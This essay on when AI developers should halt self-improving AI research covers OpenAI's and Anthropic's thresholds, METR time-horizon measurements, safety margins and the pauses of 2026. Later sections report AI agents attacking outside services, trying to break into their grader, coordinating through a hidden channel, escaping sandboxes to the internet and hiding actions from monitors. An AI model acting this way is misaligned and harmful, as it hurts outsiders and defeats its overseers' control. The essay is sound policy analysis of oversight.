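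AI progress might also speed up only on work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. A measured doubling would then overstate progress in the rest of AI. The speed-up could still be dangerous, because it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

### Four places to draw the line

People have proposed stopping, or at least taking precautions, at different points in this process:

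| Threshold | Measurement | Who measures | Response | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for several months | OpenAI | Halt until it has specified safeguards | After research has greatly accelerated |
| Anthropic's threshold | AI doubling the pace of progress | Anthropic, which invited METR to check | Stronger security and monitoring | During the acceleration, or before if based on forecasts |
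| Davidson's warning signs | Three years of software progress in 18 months, or AI doing many research tasks alone | The developer | Pause unless protections are in place | Before a threefold acceleration |
| Two-month time horizon | Length of task that AI can complete | An independent body | Halt | After acceleration begins, perhaps before it sustains itself |

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for six months, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress before it had to stop, and the months of slower acceleration beforehand would add more. The alternative trigger, a superhuman AI researcher, gives no earlier warning, because by then the company would already have the system it should be worried about.

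OpenAI's threshold is also hard to apply. The company cites the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation but gives no method for deciding whether two later models are equally far apart. The same critique points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside organisation had evaluated.

Davidson sets his danger level at a tripling of the pace of software progress. A developer that used to halve the training compute it needed once a year would then halve it three times a year, cutting it to an eighth without any new chips. He wants developers to pause at earlier warning signs unless they have strong protections, including an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions and security against a well-resourced state.

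Davidson's first sign is three years of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, if AI is plausibly the cause. The long period makes a lucky streak less likely to set off a false alarm, but if the pace doubled overnight, the sign would take 18 months to appear. He would therefore accept a year's progress in six months if AI was very likely responsible.

For sudden jumps, Davidson proposes a deliberately easy test of perhaps ten research tasks. A model that cannot do five of them alone is unlikely to triple the pace of research. If a model passes, the company would pause and investigate, for example by giving a few employees access and measuring how much faster they work, since even a model that passes might not triple the pace. He calls the proposal a rough note, but it is the most careful of the four about acting early.

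The critic of OpenAI's threshold would instead halt when the METR time horizon passes two months. This horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Two months is how long a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading AI conference, though the critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The horizon has the advantage of being a single number that outsiders can measure, but testers would need a large stock of tasks that each take people months.

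A two-month limit would probably also be reached too late. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic's latest systems could complete tasks that take people more than a working day. That is far short of two months, but by October AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic published an index in September 2026 in which Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so their errors could affect the result.

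The index measures who leads the work, which is different from how fast the research goes. If Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks but those tasks were not holding anything up, research hardly accelerates. Anthropic's threshold concerns speed, and the company's answers about it changed within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Assessment | Has AI doubled the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not yet |
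| August | Private version of the report | Probably not, but plausibly |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling |
| 5 November | METR's investigation | Overall pace about doubled, mostly because of AI |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for investors | Threshold met, judging by expected future models |

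The public and private versions of the August report differ mainly in how much uncertainty they express. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", but privately put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. A rule that requires action at a factor of two gives a company a strong reason to arrive at an estimate just below it.

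METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's larger investigation took 11 weeks and drew on about 15 interviews with staff and on test scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

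Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic would then be above a threshold for total acceleration and just below one for acceleration due to AI.

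Staff reports suggest a much larger effect, but they are weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If so, something else must be holding research back, because the company's overall progress only doubled. People may also be bad at judging their own productivity. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

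METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. A government inspector could see the evidence without publishing it.

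*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic's two seemingly contradictory statements in November can both be true. The statement in the system card is about one model, while the one in the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The filing's forecast is more useful for a stopping rule because people can act on it before the acceleration has fully arrived. But crossing Anthropic's threshold leads to better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development, and does not require a halt.

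Even a confirmed doubling would not mean that the acceleration can sustain itself, because research could settle at twice its old speed. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gives a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its successor without any human involvement.

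### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues asked 25 people about red lines, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewees included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

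The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, while almost all favoured measures to make AI research more transparent. They raised three main problems:

- **Definition.** A precise limit may not match the danger. One researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.
- **Enforcement.** Checking compliance would be difficult and might require intrusive surveillance.
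- **Timing.** A limit set too early could block useful research, and one set too late would be useless.

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold illustrates the problem of definition. Whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on which tests are used and how much of the progress is credited to AI. The usual remedy is to act at a lower reading, but this makes it more likely that the limit will come too early.

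Enforcement may also become harder. Seventeen of the researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover the stage at which the model builds its successor. Transparency would help, but it doesn't replace a threshold. METR reported publicly that research had accelerated, but nobody had agreed beforehand on what should happen next.

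The study shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so some of the researchers may have changed their minds since.

### A waiting period instead of a halt

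A waiting period avoids some of these problems because nobody has to measure how much research has accelerated. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He wants Congress to make the waiting period compulsory and let a qualified agency extend it, and he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

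The wait has more effect as the loop gets faster. A 14-day wait adds at most 8 percent to the time needed to build a generation if the work takes 180 days, but up to 70 percent if AI cuts the work to 20 days. When each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows only four.

However, these limits restrict the number of steps but not their size. The previous model can also continue the research during the wait. A company might even make each generation a bigger jump because it can build fewer of them.

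Fourteen days is also short for a serious investigation. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day period but not a 60-day one. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to wait that long alone. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that had to wait 90 days while the others did not could lose most of its lead.

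Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the stronger objection that Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety work, and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

The exemption is sensible because staff need to use the new model to learn whether it is safe. But the same work can improve both safety and capabilities. Suppose Claude spends the 14 days building a better tool for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning. Safety researchers could use the tool to catch deception, while other staff could use it to grade attempts in reinforcement learning and make the next model more capable. Anthropic could honestly call the project safety work even though it also sped up the loop in which AI improves AI.

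Outside evaluators would solve only part of this problem. Amodei wants companies to give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The evaluators could check what the model did during the wait, but they would still have to decide which projects count as safety work.

A clearer rule would restrict how the company uses the results. Anyone could use the new model to study safety or repair the company's security, but nothing it produced could go into training the next model until the wait ended. An evaluator could check this without judging the purpose of each project. Some useful alignment techniques would reach the next model later, but this is a small drawback if the delay is 90 days or less. The rule would still need a definition of a new frontier model, or a company could avoid it by making many small updates to an old one.

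If an agency could extend the wait whenever a model failed its safety tests, the waiting period would become a conditional pause. Congress would then face the problem of choosing a threshold again, because it would have to decide which results justify an extension.

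## How far before the danger point a halt must come

AI keeps improving after a test shows that it has reached the threshold for a halt, while developers analyse the result and somebody decides whether to stop. The threshold must therefore be below the danger point by at least as much as AI can improve before work stops.

Suppose an ability doubles every 100 days and a halt takes 200 days to arrange. The ability will double twice in that time, so the process has to start when it is at a quarter of the dangerous level. The general formula is:

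threshold = danger point / 2^(L/D)

Here D is the number of days the ability takes to double. L is the number of days from the last clean test (one that showed the model below the threshold) to an effective stop. L starts at that test because developers could pass the threshold the next day without knowing it.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A test score is a poor measure for this formula because it cannot keep doubling as it nears 100 percent. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how to calculate it. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how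 long people take on tasks for which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent success rate.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though its chance on any one of them may be far from even. It usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

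The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 came out at only 89 days. The table applies the formula to a 180-day delay, using these two rates and one in between. It assumes that the danger point is a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work:

| Doubling time | Divisor | Threshold |
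|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 | 39 hours |
| 122 days (about four months) | 2.8 | 58 hours |
| 207 days (about seven months) | 1.8 | 88 hours |

The 160-hour figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows what horizon would be dangerous. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, so we can infer little about biology from a figure for software.

The doubling time is uncertain too. METR cut its estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the mix of tasks changed slightly. The doubling time could also shorten during the delay if AI speeds up AI research. If it starts at 122 days and halves midway through the 180-day delay, the divisor is 4.6 instead of 2.8.

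### Allowing for errors and jumps

METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not tell whether a model had reached any of the thresholds in the table. In May 2026, it published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

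If the true horizon can be 55 hours when the estimate is 16, a cautious regulator has to divide the threshold by a further 3.4. At the fastest doubling time, this brings the total divisor to 14 and lowers the threshold from 39 hours to about 11, which Mythos Preview had already exceeded.

But if the true horizon is at the low end of the interval, the same rule would trigger a halt about eight months earlier than necessary. Better measurement would shrink that margin, and METR could start by timing people on more of its long tasks. Of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, it has timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

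Progress may also come in jumps, which the formula leaves out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, released in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes.

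A regulator could allow for jumps by dividing the threshold again, say by four, which would bring it to just under three hours. That is below the 3.6-hour time horizon that METR estimates for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on its revised tasks. Adding one worst case to another soon produces a limit that would forbid models people already use without disaster. The regulator has to choose which risks to cover, because the formula doesn't specify them.

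### Where the time goes

A METR evaluation should in theory take about a day of computing, but crashes, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch it to at least one or two weeks. METR also skips some models, and its May list of models without a measurement included GPT-5.5. If nobody tests a model, the time since the last clean test keeps growing.

Deeper investigations take much longer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a plan for six people from Apollo Research to spend four months inside OpenAI to study whether its models could covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice.

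Analysis also takes time. OpenAI warned in August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and took 25 days to confirm that it had.

How long the decision would take is the least certain part. OpenAI reached its August conclusion overnight, but it was deciding only about its own model. Companies have never had to agree on a halt with each other, so nobody knows how long that would take. Once a single company has decided, it can carry out the decision almost instantly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops model output across its research within 35 seconds of a decision.

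A two-week test, 25 days of analysis and an overnight decision take about 40 days. At the fastest doubling time, the threshold could then be set at nearly three-quarters of the danger point. With a four-month investigation and a month to decide, the delay is close to 180 days and the threshold has to be set at a quarter of it. Faster testing would help a great deal, but using faster computers to stop models would make no difference.

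Developers could also shorten the delay by pausing at the first warning and investigating afterwards. Ability would not grow while they waited for the result, so they would not need a margin for the analysis or the decision. But they would sometimes pause for a false alarm.

### The margins developers have written down

In their early safety frameworks, AI companies tried to limit the gap between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and every three months to catch later improvements. Google DeepMind, in its 2024 framework, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. Both companies have since rewritten these documents and the figures no longer apply, but they show how such a margin works.

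If training compute grows fourfold each year and better algorithms triple its effect each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A fourfold increase then takes nearly seven months and a sixfold one almost nine, so the three-month rule would usually apply first. But even in three months, the horizon could double at the fastest rate.

OpenAI's August warning about Astra worked as an early alert, but by then the model existed and may already have passed the danger point. A safety margin would have required an alert at a lower level of ability.

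The newest proposals do not specify how large the margin should be. According to figures in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI is about 0.06 of log-perplexity away from the range where it expects further transformative abilities. That gap would be a usable margin only if someone could convert it into months of progress. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block models that pass them without matching safety improvements, but he gives no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

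### Stopping too early or too late

The size of the margin should depend on how the harm from stopping too late compares with the harm from stopping too early. Suppose each month too early does 1 unit of harm and each month too late does 9. The halt should then take effect when the chance that AI has already passed the danger point reaches 10 percent. At that moment, waiting another month has a 90 percent chance of avoiding 1 unit of harm and a 10 percent chance of causing 9, so the expected gain and loss are equal. In general, the halt should take effect when that chance reaches E/(E + T), where E is the harm from a month too early and T is the harm from a month too late.

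Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach the danger point in 24 months, with a standard deviation of eight months. If halting a month too late is nine times as bad as halting a month too early, the halt should take effect in about 14 months. If it is 99 times as bad, the acceptable chance of halting too late is 1 percent, and the halt should take effect in about five months. In that case, if a halt takes six months to put into effect, the process should already have begun.

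Better forecasts would let research continue longer. If the forecast's standard deviation were four months instead of eight, the more cautious halt would not need to come until about month 15.

These calculations assume that the harm grows with each month the halt is delayed. If halting even slightly late would be fatal, society should stop once the expected loss from another month of research exceeds its value.

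The New Indian Express connects this dispute with the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that when harm would be irreversible, people should give precedence to the bad forecast. The article also gives the standard objection, which goes back to Pascal, that a large enough imagined loss can justify any pause, and that the people asking for the pause are the ones who estimate the loss. That is a good reason to want independent estimates of the risk, but it doesn't rule out a large loss.

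### Pausing early or at the last moment

Amodei's comparison of the models of 2023 to bacteria is an argument for slowing down late, when researchers have something worth studying. He is probably right about deception, since researchers can learn little about it from models that cannot deceive people. But some work does not require a capable model. METR did not need one to time people on long tasks, nor did governments need one to decide who would have the authority to order a halt.

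The surgical pause is the most extreme proposal for a late halt. A developer would save its whole lead over its rivals until the last moment, then use it for safety research. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a West two years ahead of China, which could pause for 1.9999 years and still finish first. A leading company could even do this alone, without a treaty.

The plan depends on having a long enough lead to pause. The top American companies are only a few months apart, so one of them could use up its whole lead during an investigation like Apollo's. A late pause by a single company is now a much weaker plan than it seemed in 2023, although the West as a whole may still have a useful lead over China.

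*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (MichaelDickens, 2026) argues that late pauses are also harder to maintain than early ones. By the time AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people, it will be extremely valuable, and companies will lobby hard to continue developing it. AI that is good enough to help with safety research will also help with capabilities research, perhaps more so, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If AI can replace a team of researchers, someone in a garage could break the pause without anybody noticing.

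He also doubts that a leading developer would judge the risk honestly. Pausing would certainly damage its business, while the danger of continuing would be uncertain, so the company would be under great pressure to believe that continuing was safe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly criticises Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if AI could not be built safely. He says Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop.

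Dickens concedes that if AI starts taking people's jobs, public anger could make a pause easier to impose. There is some evidence for this in a Business Times report that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have improved the chances of safety legislation.

Financial pressure has not yet proved an obstacle to short delays. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent on the day Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though they were recovering from a fall the week before. The reaction to such a short delay is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a halt with no end date.

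An early pause is easier to hold but does less for research, while a late one requires early preparation. The formula adds another reason to prepare early, because if a halt takes six months to arrange, a pause planned for the last moment has to begin six months before it.

### Whether progress jumps when a pause ends

Critics of the 2023 letter objected that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI would jump ahead when training resumed. This is called the computing-overhang argument.

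The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. The table assumes, as above, that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three. It shows the effect of a one-year pause on effective compute:

| What continues during the pause | Jump at the end | How far the pause sets AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 12 months |
| Growth in chips, at a slower twofold rate | 2-fold | 8.7 months |
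| Growth in chips, at the usual fourfold rate | 4-fold | 5.3 months |
| The usual growth in chips and half the usual progress in algorithms | 6.9-fold | 2.7 months |

Without a pause, effective compute would have grown twelvefold over the year. In every row, AI ends the year less capable than that growth would have made it, so the argument is wrong if it means that a pause gains no time. But a badly designed pause, like the one in the last row, could gain less than three months and create a large jump, which might not be worth it.

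There is little real evidence, because the halts AI companies have tried so far lasted only days or weeks. Anthropic's current delay is a small test. UA.News reports that the company is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some but by no means all of the lost time. This fits the lower rows of the table.

A rule for resuming could prevent most of the jump. It might limit the first new model to twice the effective compute of the last one tested, and require tests before the next doubling. Developers would then use the stored-up chips in steps. This would lengthen the slowdown, and companies with idle chips would press to go faster.

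### Whether accidents can be the signal

An accident shows what a system did outside a test designed to measure it, which avoids some of the problems of measurement. The best example so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. METR investigated and found that the agents also sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group and tried to break into the program grading them.

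The incident revealed failures that no capability threshold would have detected. The agents cooperated in ways nobody had asked for, and the barriers around them did not hold. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only after the attack that its models had had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training.

The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A system that can stop models in 35 seconds is little help if people take a week to notice that it is needed, or months, as with the message board. Closer monitoring can shorten this delay, but it takes more computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead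 of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

Amodei treats the attack as a warning about the whole industry. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If ability doubles every 89 days, the danger point is between 4 and 17 times the September 2026 level. If stopping takes 180 days, the process would have had to begin at once to meet the nearer date. Amodei instead asked for slower progress, which makes sense only if safety work can catch up quickly or the later date is more accurate.

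Others drew narrower conclusions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI said isolated test environments are not enough to contain capable models, and it cut its training systems off from the live internet. California's attorney general blamed the company's culture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that his lawsuit describes the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

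Some people saw little reason for new rules. The New Indian Express quotes Trump calling fear of AI a "hoax" and reports the investor David Sacks's view that liability already gives companies enough reason to avoid such behaviour. It replies that the agents harmed outsiders rather than OpenAI's customers, so the company would not ordinarily have lost business over it. Liability could still make OpenAI pay, but only after the harm was done.

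Because the incident did little damage, people could interpret it very differently. Those who already thought AI was hard to control took it as an early sign of something worse, while those who trusted ordinary engineering saw only a badly secured test. An accident would probably have to hurt many people to settle the argument.

Waiting for such an accident is risky even if survivable accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If nine survivable accidents occur for every catastrophe, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is still one in ten. The odds could also worsen as models become more capable, because failures would do more damage and models might get better at hiding them.

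Accidents would make a better signal if developers agreed in advance which ones should trigger a halt. If one of a company's most capable models gained unauthorised access to an outside system, a rule could require the company to stop training those models until independent investigators had found the cause. Nobody would have to estimate a time horizon or agree on how frightening the event was. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it paused work on its strongest models for 11 days after a model in training got onto the internet.

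Such a rule would also give companies a reason to hide accidents. Hugging Face could report the July attack because it was the victim, but if an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, nobody outside the company sees it. The rule would therefore need inspectors with access to the company's records. Even then, it would trigger a halt only after a safeguard had failed, so developers would still need a capability threshold with a margin for failures too severe to risk even once.

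## How AI companies have decided to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their research in the summer of 2026, a few months after Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. The companies chose what to stop, when to stop and when to start again.

### What the companies promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026. In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic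 may rarely have such a lead.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The main change was probably that keeping the promise had become more expensive.

Anthropic had already loosened an earlier commitment. In its 2023 policy, it sorted models into safety levels, each requiring stricter protections than the last, and promised to define level 4 before reaching level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released its first level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, without fully defining level 4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that it had capability thresholds for level 4. But it had not published the detailed tests for warning signs it had originally promised.

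OpenAI also loosened its policy. Its earlier framework barred the release of any model rated above "medium" risk, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. The April 2025 version allows the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. More recently, OpenAI has promised to respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard". This promise covers more kinds of danger than a list of thresholds, but lets OpenAI decide which risks are unacceptable.

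In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both suggested that pausing was a matter for more than one company. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, and OpenAI said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within three months, each company had paused some of its own work without waiting for the other or for a government.

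### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then checked each job before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

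Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its own work after its models took unauthorised actions against outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic had run without the models' normal cyber safeguards. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also stopped developing some new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

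OpenAI paused again on 20 September after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in the tests.

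Anthropic's latest delay began in November and affects the pretraining of its next frontier model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

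| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and early signs of Critical cyber ability | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | No |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | That run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards from smaller runs | No |
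| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within authorised limits in internal tests | Planned public release | No end date reported | None reported | The missing release, but not the test results |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by its models | Riskier reinforcement learning, outside cyber tests and some product work | Several weeks | Security criteria for reassigned teams | No |
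| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, in Anthropic's judgement | No, though it also told investors |

A threshold set in advance played a part only in August, when OpenAI paused some work with Astra because of early evidence that it might have reached the Critical level. But OpenAI cites both the attack and the finding as its reasons for slowing down, so we can't tell whether the threshold alone would have stopped any training. The GPT-6.1 decision followed a test result, which is close to a stopping rule if OpenAI chose the pass mark beforehand.

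The other pauses followed accidents or a fresh decision by management. Accidents have therefore triggered most of the pauses that thresholds were supposed to trigger, but not consistently. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents but has announced only two general pauses in training. Some of the incidents were no doubt minor, and the company found others only in a later review. But without a written rule, nobody outside OpenAI can predict which incident will be bad enough to stop its research.

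### How OpenAI ended its September pause

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it cut its research environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped their environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

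This was a serious test that clearly made the company's systems safer, but it is weaker evidence that they were safe enough. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take some effort, which a more capable model might find. A stricter condition would have been to repeat the test after the repairs until new teams of agents found no way out.

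On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported several vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. These flaws show why OpenAI's own account of its monitoring is not enough, but they don't show that it resumed too soon, because The Straits Times does not connect them to the September escape.

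Anthropic's exit criteria in the summer were better in one respect, because they gave managers something to check besides their own confidence. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. But the criteria applied to staff, and a company could meet them without showing that its next model was safe to train.

### Whether the pauses serve the companies

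Many people suspect that the companies pause, or talk about pausing, to make money. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models on 9 November, listed its shares on 19 November and published Amodei's essay about the delay on 30 November. Tech Trenches argues that all of Anthropic's warnings this year came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them.

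The dates are weak evidence because Anthropic has had many launches and financing events. Between its model release on 22 September and its listing on 19 November, it also filed its prospectus and released two more models. Every day in that period was within 17 days of one of these events, so a warning published on a random date would have looked suspicious too.

Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before the listing, as a risk to its business. Its October prospectus said the company had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month, and warned investors that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches says Anthropic described the same delay differently to two audiences. But the article accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The prospectus is the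 closest thing to outside verification for any of the 2026 pauses.

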